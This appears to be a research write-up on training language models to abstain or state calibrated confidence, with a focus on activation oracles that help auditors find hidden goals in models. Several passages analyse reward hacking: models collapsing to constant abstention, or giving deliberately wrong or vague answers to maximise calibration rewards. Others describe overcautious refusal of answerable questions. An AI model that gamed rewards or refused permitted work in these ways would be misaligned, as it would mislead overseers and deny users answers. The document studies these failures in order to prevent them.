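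Many of the lost abstentions became denials. When asked about copper horse armour, which was added after the cut-off, one reasoning model replied that no such item exists and so it would provide no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model could not know that. Under a more lenient count that accepts denials as abstentions, the findings about reasoning and release date change, so the study's evidence against reasoning depends on how denials are classified. A strict count makes sense for an activation oracle, because an auditor would make very different decisions after reading "the model has no hidden goal" than after reading "I can't tell".

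An abstention doesn't always mean that the model lacks the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions that models had answered with "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they nearly always attributed it to the question. Whether these abstentions were mistakes depends on how harmful an error is. At 66% accuracy, answering is worthwhile if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does three times as much.

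Training can change this behaviour, and some of the change carries over to new subjects. Arora and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on AbstentionBench using the F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were appropriate with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The model's score rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most careful one. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.590.

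A model can easily abstain more often by also declining questions it could have answered. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which its developers had trained to abstain when the documents do not support an answer. When given documents, it correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was trained from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. It and two similar models balanced abstaining and answering about as well as the best ordinary models.

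## Balancing accuracy against expressed uncertainty in training

The main argument for consensus sampling is that training a model to express doubt can damage it. Trust-Align 3B, for example, learned to abstain when it should, but it also refused to answer more than half of the answerable questions. Training for accuracy and training for doubt adjust the same weights, so a badly balanced reward can produce a model that guesses at everything or one that answers hardly anything. Sampling avoids this risk because it leaves the weights unchanged. That advantage matters less if some reward balances the two aims correctly and training with it works in practice.

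### Grading that counts only right answers

The usual way of grading models is already out of balance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a model scored only on accuracy should never abstain. (Adam Kalai also co-wrote the algorithm of Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, but the two papers are separate.)

Suppose a question has N possible answers, and the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". At least one of the N answers must be right, so the model's probabilities for them add up to at least 1, and the most probable answer has a probability of at least 1/N. Giving that answer therefore scores at least 1/N on average, while abstaining scores 0. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 on average.

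The proof is about tests, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. Tests also shape models indirectly, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms based on the scores. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

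One experiment shows how much an accuracy score can depend on how often a model guesses. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly when given only the question, and 46% when the prompt also told it never to abstain. That instruction gave the model no new information about the answers. A developer who compared models by accuracy alone would still have preferred the one that guessed more.

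Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model makes up answers even before this grading begins. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could use to infer them. For such facts, they show that the share of false answers from a pretrained model is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The result assumes that the probabilities the model assigns to texts are calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining encourages. Later training therefore starts from a model that already invents answers, and rewarding only accuracy does not discourage this.

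### Penalties that make abstaining too attractive

A penalty for wrong answers does give it a reason, but the penalty can be too large for what the model can do so far. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining earns 0. Early in training, the model gets 30% of the questions right, so answering earns on average

0.3 · 1 − 0.7 · 3 = −1.8

Abstaining on every question earns more reward than answering every question. If the model cannot yet tell which questions it will get right, training pushes it towards abstaining on all of them, and it soon makes too few attempts to learn from. Suppose it abstains 99% of the time and training uses 32 responses per question. For 72% of the questions, all 32 responses are abstentions with the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Only about 9% of the questions get at least one right answer to reinforce.

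Replacing the penalty with a reward for abstaining does not help. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, answering earns 0.30 on average, which is less than abstaining. Multiplying these rewards by four and subtracting three gives the rewards of the first version, so the incentives are the same.

A smaller penalty for wrong answers helps, because a model with accuracy p scores better by answering everything than by abstaining as long as the penalty is below p/(1 − p). This limit is 0.43 at 30% accuracy and 1.5 at 60%, and it does not reach 3 until accuracy is 75%. It makes sense to start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves.

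Researchers used this remedy before the current generation of language models. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, trained networks to predict the types of expressions in computer programs, such as text or number, and to abstain when uncertain. They used a loss that Liu, Wang and colleagues had introduced in 2019:

loss = −ln(o · p + s)

Here p is the probability the network gives to the right label, s is the probability it gives to abstaining, and o is a weight that sets how much a right label is worth. A prediction is worth making only if its chance of being right is above 1/o. At o = 1, no uncertain prediction meets this condition, and the network can reach a loss of zero by abstaining on every example. Bielik and Vechev therefore started with o equal to the number of labels, nine, where abstaining is worth no more than a blind guess. They then lowered o gradually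 and, unless they wanted a network that never made an error, stopped just before it abstained on every example.

Strong models can also score lower than they would by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues told four models from 2025 that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentives as a penalty of 3 or 9 for an error. The models abstained more when abstaining earned more, but at both levels all four scored less than if they had abstained on every question. If a developer had used these scores as a training reward, a model could have raised its score immediately by always abstaining.

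However, the figure of −1.8 is based on an average accuracy of 30%, and accuracy can vary widely between questions. Suppose the model gets 90% right on a quarter of the questions and 10% on the rest. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can answer only that quarter and earn 0.9 − 0.1 · 3 = 0.6 for each of those questions, or 0.15 per question overall, which is better than abstaining on every question.

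The average reward at the start of training does not decide whether a model collapses into constant abstention. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, starting from one that got only 39.7% of the HotpotQA test questions right. At the start, always abstaining would have earned more than always answering. Yet when told not to abstain, the trained model got 62.1% right, almost as many as the 63.0% of a model trained for correctness alone. Arora and colleagues did see a collapse on maths problems, with a slightly smaller reward of 0.4, so the danger is real. Damani and colleagues also warn of a milder problem, in which a model that learns to abstain on hard questions stops attempting them and so never learns to solve them.

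### When a deliberately wrong answer scores best

Scoring a stated confidence avoids the choice between answering and abstaining, but it can still reward a model for not trying to answer correctly. Suppose the reward is only a Brier term, −(q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence gets the best possible score every time.

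Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for correctness. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 63.0% to zero because it learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, the best possible score.

The reward therefore has to value correctness as well, and the question is how much. Let w be the weight of the Brier term:

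R = a − w(q − a)²

If the answer is right with probability p and the model honestly states q = p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

and the expected reward is

V(p) = p − w · p(1 − p)

With w = 1, this simplifies to p², which rises from 0 to 1 as p does, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. With w = 3, the expected reward is p(3p − 2), which is negative whenever p is below 2/3. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. For any w above 1, this happens when p is below 1 − 1/w.

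The choice of scoring rule matters as well as its weight. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, adds ln q to the reward if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. With a reward of 1 for correctness, an honest model expects

V(p) = p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.2 this is 0.20 − 0.32 − 0.18 = −0.30, so a deliberately wrong answer is again the better choice. The table compares the expected rewards:

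| Chance of being right | Brier, w = 1 | Brier, w = 3 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.32 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These results agree with the theorem behind RLCR. Damani and colleagues consider rewards of the form λa − S(q, a), where λ is the value of a right answer and S is the loss for the stated confidence. They prove that honest confidence earns the most if S is a proper scoring rule, and that the answer most likely to be right earns the most if

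S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p between 0 and 1

The second condition comes from the slope of the expected reward. When the model is already honest, a tiny change in q has almost no effect on the expected loss. A small increase in p therefore changes the expected reward at the rate λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)], which must never be negative. (The printed proof has some sign errors, but the condition is correct.)

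For a Brier term with weight w, the difference is w(1 − p)² − wp² = w(1 − 2p). Its largest value is w, at p = 0, so with λ = 1 the condition holds for every weight up to 1. RLCR uses w = 1, the largest weight that meets the condition. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is large enough.

The log score's fault matters less as λ grows. With λ = 5, a deliberately wrong answer is the better choice only when the best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being correct. Limiting the confidence used in the score to between 1% and 99% removes the fault if λ is at least ln 99 (about 4.6).

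In a toy experiment, Damani and colleagues trained one model with the Brier score and another with the log score to predict the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities, given at most five earlier draws. The models could also answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. The Brier-score model got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02. The log-score model answered −1 almost every time and got nothing right.

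The same log score caused no such collapse on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and the ECE was 0.07 instead of 0.03. Many of those questions lacked the necessary paragraphs, so deliberate errors should often have increased the reward. However, the toy task's prompt described the useless answer, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover that strategy. An unsafe reward makes this failure possible, but training does not always produce it. Similarly, a safe reward guarantees only that the desired behaviour earns the highest reward, and training may not reach that behaviour.

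### Why accuracy can still fall

One reason is RLCR's reward of p², where p is the chance of answering correctly. If p rises from 5% to 10%, a reward for correctness alone increases by 0.05 on average, but RLCR's increases by only 0.0075. If p rises from 80% to 85%, RLCR's reward increases by 0.0825. The better answer always earns more, but RLCR rewards improvement on hard questions much less than a correctness reward does, and improvement on easy questions more. A weight w below 1 would reduce this effect. With w = 0.5, the improvement from 5% to 10% is worth about 0.029.

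Grading errors also do more harm under RLCR, where a right answer with confidence q earns 2q more than a wrong answer with the same confidence. At 95% confidence, marking a right answer as wrong lowers the reward by 1.9, almost twice as much as when training rewards correctness alone. The model's confidence also has to keep up with its changing accuracy. If accuracy rises from 40% to 62% during training, a confidence that was right at the start ends up 22 percentage points too low. Reinforcement learning keeps correcting it, and Damani and colleagues suggest that this constant adjustment may help the confidence carry over to new questions.

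Shared weights are harder to assess, since any change that improves the confidence could also alter the answers. Damani and colleagues tested a partial separation. They took a model trained for correctness and trained it further with a reward only for calibration, which they applied to the analysis and confidence but not to the reasoning and answer before them. The collapse to zero did not occur, and accuracy fell by one percentage point, to 62.0%. The ECE was good, at 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The model had learned roughly how often it was right without learning which answers were right. Damani and colleagues suspect that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer reinforce each other.

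Newer evidence suggests that calibration training does have a cost. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, argue that existing methods sacrifice reasoning performance, and propose a method that sacrifices less. They trained three models on maths problems, and one of the three again on HotpotQA. The table shows average accuracy on questions similar to the training set and on unfamiliar kinds of questions:

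| Model and training set | Familiar: correctness alone | Familiar: RLCR | Familiar: RL-ARC | Unfamiliar: correctness alone | Unfamiliar: RLCR | Unfamiliar: RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-8B, maths | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% |
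| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 45.4% |

On familiar questions, RLCR was less accurate than training for correctness alone in all four cases, by 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points. On unfamiliar questions, it was more accurate in three of the four. In those three cases, training for correctness alone had made the model less accurate than before training. For example, Qwen3-8B fell from 51.4% to 47.2%, while the RLCR version scored 51.0%. The calibration reward seems to have prevented some of the damage that narrow training does to a model's other abilities.

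The smaller differences may not mean much. The familiar maths questions come from six test sets, two of which are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. If every set counts equally and the model answers each problem once, a single AIME problem moves the average by 0.56 points, which is more than the 0.3-point gap between RL-ARC and correctness training for Qwen2.5-7B. The loss of 7.4 points for Llama-8B is much harder to dismiss. Damani and colleagues found differences of less than one point on familiar questions, so the loss of accuracy evidently depends a lot on the model.

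In RL-ARC, the model reports a confidence r in its reasoning and a confidence q in its answer. The reward is RLCR's minus u(q − r)² if the answer is right, or minus v · r² if it is wrong, where u and v are adjustable weights. The first penalty discourages high confidence in a right answer that rests on doubtful reasoning. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

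The extra terms improve calibration on unfamiliar questions. In the four cases, the ECE was between 0.48 and 0.60 after training for correctness alone, between 0.20 and 0.28 with RLCR, and between 0.16 and 0.19 with RL-ARC. But honest confidence no longer earns the highest reward. With u = v = 1, the most rewarding answer confidence is

q = p/(1 + p(1 − p))

which is 40% for an answer with a 50% chance of being right. The expected reward is then p²/(1 + p(1 − p)). It still rises with p, so the model has no reason to give a worse answer, but it does have a reason to understate its confidence. On unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, understating can bring the confidence closer to the truth.

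Lee and Lee also tested the two penalties separately on Qwen2.5-7B. With only the penalty for wrong answers, accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 47.1% and the ECE was 0.15, compared with 47.3% and 0.16 with both penalties. Dropping the other penalty (u = 0) also means the model again does best by reporting its answer confidence honestly, because it can avoid the remaining penalty by setting r to zero. On this evidence, the simpler version seems preferable.

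A separate predictor of correctness can estimate confidence without reducing the model's accuracy. In Lee and Lee's comparison, such a predictor was the best method for Qwen2.5-7B at separating right from wrong answers on familiar questions, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.60 for RL-ARC. On unfamiliar questions its AUROC was 0.51, hardly better than chance, though RL-ARC reached only 0.54. With Qwen3-8B the two were equal on familiar questions, but RL-ARC was clearly better on unfamiliar ones, at 0.69 against 0.57. The separate predictor's confidence estimates may therefore be less useful on new kinds of questions.

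### Why an oracle is harder to train

All these rewards depend on being able to tell whether an answer is right. Activation oracles have plenty of training questions with known answers, such as the hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no questions that Karvonen and colleagues used. It is much harder to find answers to the open questions an auditor might ask, such as what a model is uncertain about.

A right answer also doesn't prove that the oracle read it from the activations. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle why a reasoning model was about to go back and revise its work. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason in about 230 of 2,300 cases. Only about 100 remained after they removed the cases in which an ordinary language model could work out the reason from the preceding text. A reward for right answers would often have rewarded the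 oracle for guessing from context. The confidence it learned would then partly measure how easy the reason is to guess from the text, which the auditor could read without an oracle. Removing such questions from the training set would solve this problem, but here it would also remove more than half of the right answers.

Vague answers are a different problem. Jakkli and colleagues probed an oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning from different fields, and a second model classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. A frequent answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which could be said of almost any maths problem. They call for calibration training partly because of this vagueness.

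A calibration reward alone could make the vagueness worse. Suppose an oracle can give either a specific answer with a 30% chance of being right, or a vague one that the grader accepts 95% of the time. A reward for correctness alone favours the vague answer by about three to one. With RLCR's reward of p², where p is the chance that the grader accepts the answer, the ratio is 0.90 to 0.09, or ten to one. The theorem guarantees that the answer most likely to be accepted earns the most, but for an oracle that answer may give the auditor the least information.

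One solution is to multiply the whole reward for a vague answer by a smaller factor. In this example, the factor would have to be below about 0.1 for the specific answer to earn more. It must scale both the correctness reward and the Brier term. If it scaled only the correctness reward, the Brier term would be too large relative to it for vague answers, and the oracle could again earn more from deliberate errors. The grader would also have to recognise vague answers reliably.

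Another solution is to use multiple-choice questions, which leave no room for vague answers. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle four possible descriptions of what a model was doing when it changed direction, and the oracle chose the right one 66% of the time. An ordinary language model that saw only the text at that point was right 47% of the time. The test had just 15 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but someone has to think of the right description beforehand, which an auditor searching for unknown problems often can't do.

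Even an honest expression of doubt can be hard to interpret. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether a target model was missing any information, and told the oracle to say "not sure" if it was unsure. It answered, "The assistant is not sure if it is missing any information." The doubt could be the target model's or the oracle's own. An oracle can express its doubt much more clearly as a number in a separate field than in words.

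When no answer key exists, a second language model usually has to judge the answers, and its errors pass into the confidence. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. For a question the oracle answers correctly 30% of the time, the judge accepts

0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.3 = 48%

of the answers. An oracle with perfect training would learn to state 48%, which is 18 points too high. A user who knew both of the judge's rates could correct for this, but measuring them takes labelled answers. If the judge is also more lenient towards vague answers, the correction would have to differ between vague and specific ones.

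Bauer and colleagues ran into these problems when they tried to make their oracles more specific and less likely to invent things. They first used direct preference optimization, but training was unstable and the oracles often collapsed into giving much the same answer to everything. The language model judging the answers had trouble telling good ones from bad, even with written criteria. They also tried reinforcement learning with a rubric that covered, among other things, whether an answer was specific, added insight or was obviously wrong, but this brought no significant gains either. They are now sceptical of using a language model as the judge for this kind of training, but still see promise in questions with verifiable answers.

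They had more success with different training questions. They split the target model's reasoning into two parts and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations recorded in the first. With this and several other changes, the oracles became much less vague and slightly less prone to invention. Such questions might also suit calibration training, because a judge could compare each answer with what the target model wrote next, which is easier than judging an answer about activations with no reference. But a model doesn't write down everything it represents, so the method cannot produce labels for knowledge that doesn't appear in the target's text, which is often what an auditor is looking for.

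### What sampling avoids and what it costs

Consensus sampling avoids these problems because it doesn't train the model. There is no reward to exploit, the model can't forget how to answer, and measuring the agreement rate doesn't require a judge of correctness. It needs labels only to choose and check the threshold, which takes hundreds or thousands of cases, while RLCR needed 640,000 graded responses. A user can also change the threshold at any time without retraining. A separate predictor of correctness also leaves the model unchanged, but it needs graded answers to learn from.

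Sampling still gives up right answers to avoid wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues tested what is almost the smallest possible version. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the approximate shares of all questions, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
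|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's share of right answers, by 3 to 13 percentage points. For Gemini 3 Pro, it discarded 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so the check is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The break-even point is lower for the other three models. Under accuracy-only grading, all four models score lower with the check, as they would after successful training to abstain.

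These losses affect only the answers the user sees. A user who decides that errors matter less can recover the discarded answers by lowering the threshold. RLCR also leaves this choice to the user, because the model always gives an answer along with its stated confidence. A model that stopped attempting hard questions during training doesn't, because it produces no answers to those questions that the user could recover.

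Sampling also does not make an oracle less vague. A strict filter may even favour vague answers, because two vague answers are more likely to match than two specific ones. An auditor who wants to reject vague answers before counting needs a reliable way to recognise them, which training also requires.

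## Both approaches tested on the same models

Torrielli and colleagues tested consensus sampling, written confidence and three other ways to measure confidence on the same activation oracles and questions. None of the oracles had been trained to report their confidence. The study therefore shows how well sampling works on current oracles and that written confidence fails without training, but not how well written confidence would work with training.

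### The task and the five methods

The task is the secret-word game, with a separate copy of the target model for each of 20 words. Each copy is given 100 short prompts, such as "Hint me", one at a time, and the researchers record its activations at the last ten tokens. The oracle receives these activations and one of three questions, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Each method is therefore tested on 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 cases per oracle.

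The answers are easy to check. The word never appears in the target model's input text, so an oracle that only reconstructs this text will get the answer wrong. An oracle without the activations would receive the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues had already released oracles for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Torrielli and colleagues added a community-made oracle for Gemma-3-27B and trained one themselves for Qwen3.6-27B. All four follow the same training recipe. The five methods are:

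- **Answer probability.** The oracle writes its most likely answer, and the software multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer word.
- **Agreement.** The oracle answers 20 times, and the agreement rate is the confidence.
- **Written number.** After answering, the oracle is asked, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" and writes a number.
- **Label scoring.** The oracle gets the same question with five possible replies, from "very low" to "very high". Instead of letting it write one, the software computes the probability of each label. The probability of "very high" serves as the confidence.
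- **Candidate scoring.** The software computes how likely the oracle is to write each of the 20 possible secret words, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and picks the most likely word. Only this method needs a list of possible answers.

### Results on four oracles

On Qwen3-8B, agreement was the best calibrated method, and candidate scoring was the most accurate and separated right from wrong answers best:

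| Method | Text generations | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 1 | 41.4% | 0.255 | 0.840 | 0.246 |
| Agreement (T = 1) | 20 | 40.2% | 0.057 | 0.829 | 0.163 |
| Written number | 2 | 41.4% | 0.582 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| Label scoring | 1, plus scoring 5 labels | 41.4% | 0.425 | 0.812 | 0.387 |
| Candidate scoring | 0, plus scoring 20 words | 64.6% | 0.078 | 0.940 | 0.100 |

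As a baseline, giving every answer a confidence of 41.4% would produce a Brier score of 0.414 · 0.586 = 0.243. Answer probability ranks the answers well but has a slightly worse Brier score than this baseline. It covers only one wording of each answer, so its values are far too low. Among the methods that let the oracle answer freely, only agreement beats the baseline on this oracle.

Voting did not make the oracle more accurate, although it does make chat models more accurate on maths problems. The oracle's single most likely answer was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the most common of 20 sampled answers and 28.5% for the most common of the first three. A user who can draw only a few samples might do better keeping the most likely answer and using the samples only to judge how reliable it is, although the study did not test this.

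The results for the other three oracles, with the ECE first and the AUROC second, are as follows:

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement (T = 1) | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Written number | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Label scoring | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
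| Candidate scoring | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

Candidate scoring has the highest AUROC on every oracle, and the written number has the lowest AUROC and the highest ECE. Torrielli and colleagues repeated the comparison on random resamples of the words, prompts and questions. Both methods kept their ranks in at least 98% of them, so these results do not depend on a few unusual words or prompts.

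### Why the written number fails

The oracles almost always write a number close to 100. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" in essentially every case and was right in 21.7% of them, so its ECE is 1 − 0.217 = 0.783 and its AUROC is 0.5. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle had an AUROC of 0.404, which means it tended to write higher numbers for wrong answers than for right ones. In two cases with the secret word "blue", it wrote 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, while the agreement rates were 75% and 10%.

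Label scoring uses the same question but gives much more useful results, raising the AUROC on Qwen3-8B from 0.516 to 0.812. The most likely label is still "very high" nearly every time, so writing out only that label would be no more informative than writing a number. But the label's probability varies from case to case and is usually higher when the answer is right. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the useless numbers to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are right.

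This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train an oracle to state its confidence, because the oracle already contains the information and would mainly need training to report it. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary models.

Label scores are not yet reliable probabilities, however. Label scoring was the best calibrated of the five methods on both 27B oracles, but its ECE on Qwen3-8B was 0.425. Calibration also depends heavily on the formula. The ECE on Qwen3.6-27B rises from 0.069 to 0.329 if the confidence is a weighted average of the five labels, counted as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. There is no particular reason for the probability of writing "very high" to equal the chance of being right, so the good results on two oracles may be partly luck. An auditor would need cases with known answers to check whether label scoring is well calibrated on another oracle.

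### Where agreement does worse

Agreement failed most clearly on Gemma-2-9B at the default temperature of 1. The most common answer was right 21.9% of the time, and the ECE was 0.177. Treating the agreement rate as a probability gave a Brier score of 0.183, so an auditor would do better by assigning every answer the average accuracy of 21.9%, which would score 0.171. The agreement rate still had some value for ranking the answers, with an AUROC of 0.724.

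A higher temperature corrects most of this overconfidence. On Gemma-2-9B, the ECE falls to 0.054 at T = 1.5 and 0.040 at T = 1.75. The best temperature tested was 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, 1.3 for Gemma-3-27B, 1.75 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. Because it differs between oracles, the rule that matches average agreement to accuracy needs a few labelled words from each oracle. Without labels, T = 1 remains the safe default for free answers, because its highest ECE on any oracle is 0.177, compared with 0.255 for answer probability and 0.425 for label scoring.

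Choosing the sampling temperature to improve calibration can make the answers worse. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the ECE from 0.147 to 0.077, but it also lowers accuracy from 22.5% to 17.2% and AUROC from 0.851 to 0.770. Sampling at a lower temperature and correcting the confidences afterwards is better if enough labels are available. At T = 0.7, the same oracle had an AUROC of 0.863 and, after such a correction, an ECE of 0.016 on secret words not used to fit it. The correction took ten labelled words, while five are enough to choose a temperature.

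Torrielli and colleagues also tried varying the input instead of the random choices. They added the target's activations at five strengths, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and measured how often the most common answer came up. The AUROC was 0.763 on Qwen3-8B and between 0.495 and 0.725 on the other oracles, less informative than ordinary sampling on every one. The share of five answers that agree is also too coarse to serve as a probability, but it may still work as a quick test of whether an answer is stable.

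### What a list of candidates adds

Using the list of possible answers raised accuracy from 41.4% to 64.6% on Qwen3-8B and more than doubled it on Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B. When the oracles answered freely, at least 98% of their wrong answers contained none of the 20 possible words. Candidate scoring excludes generic replies such as "secret", which take up probability that might otherwise go to the secret word. It found the right word in 32% to 48% of the cases where the free answer contained none of the 20 words.

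More sampling would not recover all of this information. In 44% of the Qwen3-8B cases, none of the 20 samples contained the secret word. Even a user who could always pick out the right sample would therefore be right at most 56% of the time, below the 64.6% for candidate scoring. When no sample contained the word, candidate scoring found it 23% to 30% of the time, depending on the oracle, compared with 5% for random guessing.

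If the secret is missing from the list, candidate scoring still picks a word, and it may do so with high confidence because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The lists in the study always included the secret. If accuracy when the secret is listed stays the same as in the study, an auditor's list for Qwen3-8B would have to contain the secret more than 64% of the time (0.414/0.646) for candidate scoring to be more accurate than a free answer. On the other oracles, this threshold ranges from 37% to 79%.

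An auditor searching for an unknown objective usually cannot list all the possible answers, but a yes-or-no question has only two. For such a question, the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" can be more useful than its reply, as Bauer and colleagues found on the sycophancy task.

### Rescaled answer probability

Once an auditor has labelled cases, answer probability becomes a serious rival to agreement at a twentieth of the number of generations. Its main fault is that its values are on the wrong scale, which a simple correction can fix. Platt scaling, for example, replaces a confidence q with

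q′ = 1/(1 + e^(−(a · ln(q/(1 − q)) + b)))

and chooses the numbers a and b that best fit the labelled cases. As long as a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, so the AUROC does not change.

Torrielli and colleagues fitted this correction on ten of the secret words and tested it on the other ten. The table gives the ECE on the test words:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
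|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, raw | 0.172 | 0.142 | 0.072 | 0.184 |
| Answer probability, rescaled | 0.128 | 0.030 | 0.101 | 0.040 |
| Agreement (T = 1), raw | 0.061 | 0.145 | 0.225 | 0.123 |
| Agreement (T = 1), rescaled | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.035 |

After rescaling, agreement is slightly better calibrated than answer probability on every oracle, but this result comes from a single split of the 20 words. Answer probability has the higher AUROC on two oracles and agreement on the other two. The largest AUROC difference is on Gemma-2-9B, where agreement reaches 0.724 and answer probability 0.666. On the other three, agreement's 19 extra generations would be hard to justify once labels are available.

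Rescaling also made two of the eight results worse, because the difficulty of one set of words is a poor guide to the difficulty of the next. When the researchers instead split the cases at random, so that every secret word occurred in both halves, the ECE of answer probability on Qwen3-8B fell to 0.018. For a new secret, an auditor should expect an ECE much closer to the 0.128 measured on new words. On the random split, even the written number reached an ECE of 0.009, but only by becoming an estimate of the oracle's average accuracy, and it got no better at picking out the right answers.

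One-word answers are also a favourable case for answer probability. With full sentences, counting samples by meaning should have a larger advantage.

### Oracles trained to make fewer false claims

It is still unknown whether a trained report would do better than the written number. No one appears to have published an activation oracle with the calibration training that *Current activation oracles are hard to use* called for. A newer recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) combines questions about users with predicting text, responses and reasoning steps, but lists no examples of stated confidence.

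The closest work tries to make descriptions of activations more truthful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studies pairs of models in which one describes a target model's activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, but the descriptions often contain false details. Bazzani and Mossing therefore added 50 rounds of training in which a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The judge could compare each description with the text the target model had read and with several likely continuations.

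The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The main drawback was that the models became less likely to detect concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. But when Bazzani and Mossing applied the judge's reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary version invented a connection with "Loyola Chicago", while the version with the reward throughout described a "likely university setting". The second description is less wrong but less useful, and an auditor cannot work out from "likely" how probable the university setting is.

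Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, had more success with preference training than Bauer and colleagues did. Their model reconstructs the original text from a single activation, and a second model answers questions using only the reconstruction. They generated eight reconstructions per activation and trained the model to prefer those that preserved the meaning, names and numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score for questions about details rose from 0.500 to 0.624 after four rounds of training. An activation oracle trained on the same data scored 0.465. The share of highly repetitive outputs also rose, from 0.6% to 28.4%.

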